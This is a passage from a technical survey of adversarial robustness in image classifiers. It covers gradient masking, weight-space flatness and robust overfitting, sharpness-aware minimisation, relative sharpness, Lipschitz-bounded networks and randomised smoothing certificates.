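4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** A guided search should do better than guessing.
5. **A larger budget doesn't help.** When the $\ell_2$ budget rose from 0.5 to 2.0, the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy fell only from 71.17% to 69.05%.

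Sometimes a failed attack makes it obvious that the gradient is misleading. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated a CIFAR-10 defence from a leading computer security conference. The model had 92% accuracy on clean images, and its designers' own attack raised this to 100% on the images he tested, so the gradient was evidently pointing the wrong way. When Carlini reversed the direction of the search by changing one character in the code, accuracy fell to 5%.

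Passing all five tests doesn't prove that a model is free of masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that the tests might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat passing them as sufficient evidence. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this practice, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

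A yes-or-no verdict on gradient masking can also be misleading. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that a model that does very well against white-box attacks but only fairly well against black-box attacks probably combines masking with a real improvement in robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and calls for a metric that would measure its extent without requiring a new attack for every model.

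It can be hard to tell whether a compression defence is robust or only masks its gradients. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed and reconstructed ImageNet photographs before classifying them. Under adaptive attacks at 8/255, accuracy was 0.24% with JPEG compression. With a learned compressor called CRDR, it was 21.18% when the compressor was set to produce realistic detail and 8.60% when it was set to produce less. The researchers checked for masking, in part by guiding attacks with a second network that imitated the compressor, and concluded that realism itself makes the defence harder to break. But their attacks normally ran for only ten steps. Logit squeezing had looked robust after 40 steps, so the 21.18% could still fall under a longer attack.

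### Loss plots as evidence

Papers on robustness often plot the loss around an image as a surface over two directions. A rugged surface can be a useful warning. Mosbach and colleagues saw many local peaks in such plots for the logit pairing methods, which helps explain why short attacks failed. A smooth surface can't rule out masking, for three reasons.

First, a plot along two directions shows very little of the input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 dimensions, so a random plane contains on average only 2/3072 of the squared length of any given perturbation. The cosine between an adversarial direction and its closest match in the plane is typically about 0.026. The loss surface can therefore look flat across the whole plot even when the decision boundary is close in a direction the plot omits.

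Second, using the gradient as one of the plot's directions helps only if the gradient is informative. If masking makes it point in the wrong direction, the plot shows the region the attack was already searching. Zou and colleagues plotted the loss along the attack direction and a perpendicular one, for a single CIFAR-10 image. The reinforcement-trained network had the smaller range of losses, which is consistent with a weaker gradient but gives no information about the thousands of other directions.

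Third, the scale of the plot can hide the relevant detail. Goodfellow drew the 255-step staircase at two magnifications. At the lower one it looks like a straight line, although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Conversely, the rescaled linear classifier's loss at $s=10$ stays below 0.00005 up to a distance of 1 from the image, so a plot of that region would look flat even though the boundary is only 2 from the image.

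### The value of raising an attacker's costs

Defenders reply that a harder search still has some practical value. Zou and colleagues argue that many real-world evaluations use PGD by default, so a model that resists it forces attackers to put effort into more sophisticated methods. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, discusses but does not adopt the related view that probabilistic protection from a complex system of defences may be enough for security.

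A model that takes more time or computation to attack can deter an attacker with little time or money. But this is a different property from robust accuracy, which assumes that the attacker searches well. Athalye and colleagues argue that two models are equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often against both, even if it takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other.

An attacker may also need little extra computing time. They can avoid the reinforcement-trained network's gradients by building adversarial examples on a supervised network, which takes about 20 minutes to train on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about 300 minutes for the defended model. Masking gradients also gives little protection against an attacker who can only query the model, since such an attacker doesn't use its gradients.

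Whether partial protection is good enough depends on the application. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate election in which the leader is 2 points ahead and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. A dishonest printer adds a perturbation to the trailing candidate's empty bubble on every ballot, and it fools the classifier 10% of the time. If 30% of the voters warned about a double vote submit their ballots anyway, the trailing candidate wins by about half a point, even though the classifier's robust accuracy is 90%.

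Some designers now accept that hiding gradients fails and instead try to make them differ from one another. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place several small filters in front of a classifier and use one at random. They train the filters so that the loss gradients through different filters point in different directions. According to their theorem, a perturbation built for one filter will then rarely work on the others.

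The theorem doesn't cover a perturbation built for all the filters together. Suppose four filters give gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. Their average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt4=0.5$ with each, so a first-order attack that takes a small step along it still raises the loss through every filter, at half the maximum rate.

Guesmi and Shafique also test attacks that take the filters into account, and report that DRIFT withstands them better than earlier defences do. Their figure of 74.30% under AutoAttack on ImageNet comes from a different test, in which the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the filters, so it measures how well the defence works while it remains secret.

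## Flat minima in the weights: a different landscape

Researchers have also looked for robustness in the weight landscape, where the data stay fixed and the weights vary. Training ends near a minimum of the loss. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. In the 1990s Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks at flat minima do better on new data. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) explains this by the distance between the decision boundary and the training images. Changing the weights shifts the boundary, and at a sharp minimum the boundary is so close to the images that a small shift misclassifies some of them. At a flat minimum the boundary should be farther away, which robustness also requires.

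### Rewriting an attack as a change of weights

In a linear layer the link is exact. The layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, a suitable change of weights would have produced the same output:

$$W(x+\delta)=(W+\Delta W)\,x,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2},\qquad \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W\|_F}\le\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

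Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 has about 6% of the image's length, so it matches a weight change of at most 6%. If the loss on that image stays low under every weight change of that size, the attack fails.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, start from an informal version of this argument. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to gradients. For a single image and a fully connected first layer, the chain rule gives

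$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2\le\frac{\|W\|_F}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W L\|_F ,$$

so a small weight gradient implies a small input gradient.

Deep networks weaken the argument in several ways. The matrix $\Delta W$ depends on the image and the perturbation, and an attacker chooses a new perturbation for each image. The weight landscape, however, usually shows the loss averaged over many images under the same weight change. That average can stay low in every direction even if each direction sharply raises the loss on a different few images. Convolutional layers also reuse a small filter across the whole image, so changing the filter can't reproduce an arbitrary change to the pixels. Finally, the perturbation may grow as it passes through the network, and the matching weight change in later layers can then be too large to stay within the region where the loss is flat.

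### Rescaling a network changes its curvature

A more basic problem is that raw curvature over the weights can change while the network's function stays the same. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The curvature falls 100-fold along the first layer's weights and rises 100-fold along the second's. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to make a network's minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing its function. The resulting networks all have the same input landscape, so the raw weight Hessian cannot determine how robust they are.

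Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that rescaling an adversarially trained network changed its largest Hessian eigenvalue but not its robustness. Scaling the network up by a factor of two reduced the eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and scaling it down by the same factor raised it to 7,936. Later measures avoid this problem by judging each weight change relative to the size of the layer's weights. Even with these measures, the value of flatness is disputed. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

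### Robust overfitting

Weight-space flatness became important in adversarial training because of a problem that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) identified in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network's error rate on test images under PGD fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the loss on adversarially perturbed training images kept falling. On ImageNet at 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. This rarely happens in ordinary training. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden collapse, robust overfitting sets in gradually and also affects training with multi-step attacks.

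Stopping training early was a strong remedy. With it, the 2017 method of Madry and colleagues matched TRADES, which had a reported error of 43.4% and had seemed a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They chose the stopping points using test results, so the early-stopped figures slightly understate the error.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

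Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, connected robust overfitting to the weight landscape. After 200 passes through the data, their ResNet-18 withstood attack on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. They plotted the adversarial loss, which is the loss on images perturbed by PGD, while moving the weights in random directions. The surface was flat until test robustness peaked, and became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

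Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), penalises this sharpness directly:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

Each image has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all images share the weight perturbation $v$. The limit $\gamma$ on $v$ in each layer $l$ is relative to the size of that layer's weights, so rescaling a layer doesn't change the limit's effect. At each training step, PGD perturbs a batch of images, and then one gradient step moves the weights to increase the loss on that batch. Training computes its update at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original ones. A typical $\gamma$ is 0.5%, and the extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

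On a ResNet-18, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. The best robust accuracy during training rose much less, from 52.79% to 55.39%, so most of the benefit came from preventing overfitting. On a larger network evaluated with AutoAttack, AWP raised robust accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for standard adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. It added only half a percentage point to a method that already used extra unlabelled images.

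Flatness in the weights narrows the gap between training and test robustness, which is useful only if training robustness is high. Among the methods that Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping gave the flattest weight landscape but not the highest test robustness, because the network had also learned less from its training images. Raising $\gamma$ to 2% gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap of any AWP setting, but it lowered robustness on both training and test images.

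Stutz and colleagues checked the connection across a wide range of training methods. They measured how much the adversarial loss rises when every layer's weights move in a random direction by up to half their length. Across models, this average-case flatness correlated at 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. The correlation was only 0.54 when they moved the weights in the worst direction they could find, which is the kind of direction AWP targets.

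Their results with early stopping suggest that flatness was tracking how much the networks had overfitted. At the end of training, the most robust group of methods had an average error of 54.3% under AutoAttack, and the least robust group had 61.0%. With early stopping, the same two groups had 53.6% and 54.4%. Before overfitting, the sharper networks had been almost as robust as the flatter ones.

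### Evidence from the input landscape and the data

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, traced robust overfitting to the input landscape instead. They treated the adversarial loss as the clean loss plus the rise caused by the attack. Lowering the clean loss tends to steepen the input gradients away from the training images, while lowering the rise restrains them. As training continues, the input landscape becomes more curved and the training attack produces a smaller share of the rise that 50 steps of PGD would, so the restraint weakens and the gradients grow. Penalising the input gradients reduced robust overfitting, as did subtracting the clean loss from the training objective, which supports this account.

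More data also helps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 million generated images, and its best model came at the end of training. Without those images, the best model came after fewer than 90 of 400 passes through the data.

Flattening the weight landscape, smoothing the input landscape and adding data all reduce robust overfitting, so the success of any one remedy doesn't show what causes the overfitting. Walter and colleagues cite an analysis by Sekitoshi Kanai and colleagues, who concluded that enforcing smoothness over inputs often makes the loss less flat over the weights. If so, AWP may partly counteract a side effect of adversarial training.

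### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Flattening the weight landscape might also produce robustness without any adversarial examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve accuracy on clean images, allows a test of this. It minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_{w+v}(x_i),y_i\big).$$

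This is AWP's objective without the perturbations $\delta_i$ and with an absolute rather than relative limit on the weight change. As in AWP, a single gradient step approximates the worst weights.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, measured how sharpness-aware minimization affects robustness. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

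| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM gains 20 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100 without losing clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest it as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more, but in their results mild adversarial training looks like the better trade-off in many cases. With a training budget of only 16/255, it reached 74.3% clean and 57.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy was more than twice SAM's, and its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower. SAM's gain also varied with the architecture, from 11.9 points for the ResNet-18 to only 2.4 for a wider network.

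To explain the gain, Zhang and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and $n$ weak features, whose averages lean towards the label by only $\eta$. A small perturbation can reverse the weak features. Let $R$ be the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the others. Ordinary training, adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon$ and SAM with a small radius $\rho$ give

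$$R_0=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\eta},\qquad R_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\varepsilon}\,R_0,\qquad R_{\mathrm{SAM}}\approx\Big(1+\tfrac23\rho^2\Big)R_0 .$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=\rho=0.05$, adversarial training doubles the reliance on the robust feature, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The model therefore predicts the direction of SAM's effect and shows why that effect is weaker than adversarial training's. However, a result about a linear classifier may not carry over to deep networks. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) makes the same criticism and offers an extension to deep networks with many classes.

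Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, dispute that SAM works by making networks learn robust features. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an adversarial example for one copy also changed the outputs of the others. If it barely did, they classed it as an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to one set of weights. Bugs were common at small budgets. At larger ones, attacks mostly exploited patterns that all the copies had learned from the data. SAM protected mainly against the bugs, which fits its success at small budgets and suggests that the benefit will shrink as the budget grows.

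### Relative sharpness

Walter and colleagues examined the link between weight-space flatness and robustness in a single layer. They split a network into a feature extractor $\varphi$, which turns an image into a vector of $m$ activations, a weight matrix $w$, which turns these into $k$ scores, and a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities $\hat y$. They call the layer with weights $w$ the penultimate layer. For one image and cross-entropy loss, its relative sharpness is

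$$\kappa=\|w\|_F^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_w)=\|w\|_F^2\;\|\varphi(x)\|_2^2\;\sum_{j=1}^k\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j),$$

where $H_w$ is the Hessian over $w$ and its trace is the sum of its eigenvalues.

The sum over labels measures the network's uncertainty. With two labels, it is 0.5 when both are equally likely and 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99, and it approaches zero as the network becomes certain. The factor $\|\varphi(x)\|^2$ appears because the same weight change alters the score more when activations are larger. The factor $\|w\|^2$ makes the measure relative, so doubling the weights and halving the activations leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. Rescaling individual neurons by different amounts can still change it, as *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), an earlier version of the work, points out. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so relative sharpness doesn't depend on whether a confident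 answer is right.

The analysis of one layer can extend to earlier layers in a ReLU network. Between creases, the network's layers are linear and add no curvature of their own, so if the curvature at the output is zero, it is also zero over the weights of every earlier layer. The argument doesn't cover the creases themselves, or transformers, whose attention layers add curvature.

### The bound on the loss increase

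Proposition 8 in the paper limits how much an attack can raise the loss. For any $\xi$ within an $\ell_2$ distance $\delta$ of the image $x$,

$$L(\xi)-L(x)\;\le\;\frac{\delta^2L_\varphi^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3\,k\,m\,L_\varphi^6}{24\,r^3}.$$

The proof first bounds the relative change in the activations. If the feature extractor $\varphi$ changes by at most $L_\varphi$ per unit of input distance and its output has length at least $r$, the activations change by a fraction of at most $\Delta=L_\varphi\delta/r$. Walter and colleagues then rewrite this as a change of the weights $w$ by the same fraction, as in the linear case. Finally, they expand the loss around $w$. The second-order term is at most $\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa$, and a bound on the third derivatives limits the remainder.

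The proposition assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1 and that $w$ is at a minimum of the loss on the given image, which removes the first-order term. The second assumption is demanding because the cross-entropy gradient over $w$ for a single image is zero only if the network gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1. In that case, $\kappa$ is also zero. A real network has a first-order term, which the paper includes in a more general inequality.

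The cubic term is also missing a factor of $\|w\|_F^3$, because the proof uses $\Delta$ for the length of the weight change, which is $\Delta\|w\|_F$. As a result, the printed bound can fail when $w$ is multiplied by a large number. If the network classifies the image correctly, $\kappa$ approaches zero as the multiplier grows, and the bound approaches a constant. But the loss at a misclassified point within distance $\delta$ grows in proportion to the multiplier and eventually exceeds the bound. With the factor restored, low sharpness still limits the loss close to the image, but over a distance that shrinks as the weights grow.

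### What the rescaling experiment measures

Walter and colleagues used the same multiplication to control sharpness without retraining. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and multiplied $w$ by factors $s$ from 0.25 to 50. They attacked the original network in 25 small steps from each image, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.025, one-twentieth of the usual size, and measured the loss of each rescaled network along the resulting paths. At small $s$ the loss rose steadily from the first step. At $s=50$ it stayed almost constant over a wide basin around the image and then rose sharply. Flatter networks had wider basins, but the basins were still too narrow to prevent label flips.

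As with the rescaled linear classifier, multiplying the scores by $s$ changes the loss but not the labels or the decision boundary. At large $s$, the edge of the basin is where the label flips, so the basin's width measures the existing distance to the decision boundary.

The experiment does give some evidence about decisions. Images with lower sharpness in the original network had wider basins, clearly on CIFAR-10 and less so on CIFAR-100. Since $w$ is the same for every image, the differences in sharpness come from confidence and the size of the activations. Within one network, low sharpness can therefore indicate that an image lies further from the boundary. Sharpness can't be used to rank different networks, because $s$ changes their sharpness without changing any of these distances.

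In a second test, accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 rose from 0% at $s=1$ to 93% at $s=100$, the same as the accuracy on clean images. But the adversarial examples from $s=1$ still fooled all the rescaled networks, because rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels. The true robust accuracy was therefore 0% throughout, so Walter and colleagues describe the effect as gradient masking.

### The flat regions where attacks end

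Walter and colleagues also tracked sharpness along ordinary PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, relative sharpness rose for about three steps, peaked around the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. They call the flat region at the end the uncanny valley, and found it in four convolutional architectures and on both CIFAR datasets. In networks with mild adversarial training, the peak came later in the attack. Attacks on networks trained at budgets above 5/255 mostly stayed in sharp regions, and attacks on language models rarely reached a truly flat region.

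The formula for $\kappa$ explains the pattern. Uncertainty is greatest near the boundary, where two labels have similar probabilities, and vanishes once the network assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong label. Low sharpness at an image is therefore not evidence that the network classified it correctly.

The word "valley" is misleading in one respect, because relative sharpness measures curvature, and a surface without curvature can still be steep. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $\hat y-y$, where $y$ is the vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Its length is greatest, at $\sqrt2$, when the network is certain of a wrong label. The attack therefore ends on a steep, straight slope, where the loss against the correct label is high. The surface is level only for the loss against the label that the network now predicts.

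In a preliminary test, a threshold on relative sharpness separated clean images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy. The test did not include attacks designed to evade the threshold. An attacker who knew about the threshold could look for an image that the network misclassifies with only about as much confidence as it has on clean images.

### Learning rates and the stability of explanations

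In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) revive the link between the weight and input landscapes to make attributions more robust. They argue that training with a large learning rate lowers input curvature. Large updates tend to throw the weights out of sharp minima and into flatter ones, and the layers' multiplicative structure passes some of that flatness on to the input. Under their theorem, the larger of two constant learning rates gives an expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian that is no higher, up to constants. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that training is stable and close to convergence, and that a ratio governing the transfer from weights to inputs doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. The ratio compares the size of each layer's activations with the size of its weights and with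 how strongly those activations respond to the input.

Robustness here means the stability of attributions, maps that show which pixels most influenced a prediction. Many such maps are computed from the input gradient. Low curvature keeps that gradient nearly the same between neighbouring images, so the maps stay stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues report more stable maps using about a quarter of the training resources needed by methods that penalise curvature explicitly. Maps based on attention weights in standard transformers often did not show this benefit.

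A stable attribution doesn't imply a stable prediction. A linear classifier's score has the same gradient at every image, so no perturbation can change an attribution map based on that gradient. FGSM can still fool the classifier.

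## Guaranteed smoothness: Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing

The CLEVER score divides the top label's lead over another label by an estimate of how fast that lead can shrink as the input changes. If a proven upper bound replaces the estimate, the result is a distance within which no change to the input can make the other label overtake the top one.

### A certificate from the margin

Let $F_j(x)$ be the network's score for label $j$, let $y$ be the label with the top score at $x$, and let $m$ be its lead over the runner-up. Suppose that each difference $h_j=F_y-F_j$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, so it changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Then for every other label $j$,

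$$h_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\;h_j(x)-K\|\delta\|_2\;\ge\;m-K\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\|_2<m/K$, so no change smaller than $m/K$ alters the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation to certify large networks and trained them to enlarge the guaranteed radius. Designers often know a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole vector of scores. The difference between two scores then has a constant of at most $\sqrt2\,L$, which gives a radius of $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$.

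The masking objection doesn't apply to the proof, because the proof bounds the function at every point within the radius and doesn't depend on any search. Goodfellow's staircase, whose robustness CLEVER overestimated, has jumps and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant, so its certified radius is zero. A valid certificate never overstates the robust radius, though masking can make it too small to be useful.

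A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the budget. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an attack.

### Building networks with a known bound

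For a smooth function, the smallest valid $K$ is the largest gradient norm anywhere, which is intractable to compute for a large network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound and takes little computation. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

The product is usually far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Take two layers that each act on two numbers:

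$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If two layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 2 but together leave every input unchanged, multiplying their constants gives a bound of 4 for the pair, while the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the bound exceeds a million and the true constant is still 1, so the radius certified from the bound is more than a million times too small.

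Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, so any number of them in sequence still has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to obtain them. The first penalises $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ during training, which brings the weights close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee it. The second learns an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and uses $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is always orthogonal. The third restricts the optimiser to the set of orthogonal matrices.

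ReLU activations discard negative values, so the slope tends to shrink from layer to layer and the network can't be as steep as its bound allows. Many designs replace them with functions that sort values or take absolute values, which preserve the length of the gradient. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet achieved certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

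A small Lipschitz constant $L$ guarantees little without a large margin between the top two class scores, so networks are typically trained with a loss that encourages a margin of at least $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance to be guaranteed. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 guaranteed its prediction up to a distance of 0.24, with a margin of only about 0.34.

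The guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. A common routine for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes $K$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a published certifier that had reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58. Attacks produced more adversarial examples within that budget than the reported accuracy allowed.

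*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) set new records for certificates of this kind. Its networks have up to two billion weights and use the optimiser that keeps weight matrices orthogonal. They shift some channels by one pixel instead of using ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the image borders, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve length exactly.

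| Dataset | $\ell_2$ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network was also trained on generated images. Its budgets are all below the usual 0.5 (about 128/255). A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by less than one colour level.

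### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate for any classifier, without knowing anything about its layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classify each copy with a base classifier and return the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label under the noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The majority label then stays the same for every change smaller than

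$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

$$R=0.25\times\big(1.28-(-1.28)\big)\approx 0.64 .$$

To prove the two-label case, Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier would lose the most votes when the image moves by $\delta$. It is a linear one with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share of votes for the original label falls from $p_A$ to

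$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.32 can reduce the share from 90% to about 74%, and a change of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. Since some base classifier reaches this worst case, nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

The result is another Lipschitz certificate. For any base classifier, the function $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$, where $p_c(x)$ is the probability of label $c$ under the noise, has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$. The difference between two such functions has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$. In the example, the lead $m$ is 2.56 and $K$ is 4, so $m/K$ is again 0.64. The base classifier can be as rugged as Goodfellow's staircase, because averaging over the noise smooths the surface. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, and the base classifier may remain vulnerable.

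The base classifier must recognise very noisy images. At $\sigma=0.5$ the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Later methods first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to undo noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. The table compares their ImageNet results with the original ones.

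| $\ell_2$ budget | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 29% |

At a budget of 1, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as LipNeXt does. The newer figures come from only 100 test images, so the 64% has a standard error of about 5 points, but the lead is much larger. On CIFAR-10, the best smoothing result in the comparison is 63.4% at a budget of 0.5, higher than the 55.8% LipNeXt reaches at a smaller budget of 108/255.

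### What smoothing costs

No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on an estimate from random samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 such images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Certifying an image with a Lipschitz network takes only one pass through the network.

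Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on $p_A$ is only about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. More noise extends the radius but destroys detail in the image. In the original ImageNet experiments, accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at $\sigma=0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma=1$.

In the usual setting, the procedure also has up to a 0.1% chance per image of certifying a radius that is too large. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable for security-critical uses. Cohen and colleagues found that requiring higher confidence changed certified accuracy very little, so the rate can be made much lower.

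In everyday use, a system would take fewer samples and abstain when the vote is close. With 100 samples, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to just inside the certified radius, where the votes are nearly tied. The majority label stays the same, but the system often abstains.

### The difficulty with $\ell_\infty$ budgets

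Gaussian smoothing certifies an $\ell_2$ radius. Changing each of $d$ pixel values by up to $r$ can produce a change of $\ell_2$ length $r\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_2$ radius $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. Certifying an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore requires $R\approx1.74$. At $\sigma=0.5$, the base classifier would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the noisy copies. For a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph (150,528 values), the $\ell_2$ radius of 3 in the last row of the table guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only about two colour levels.

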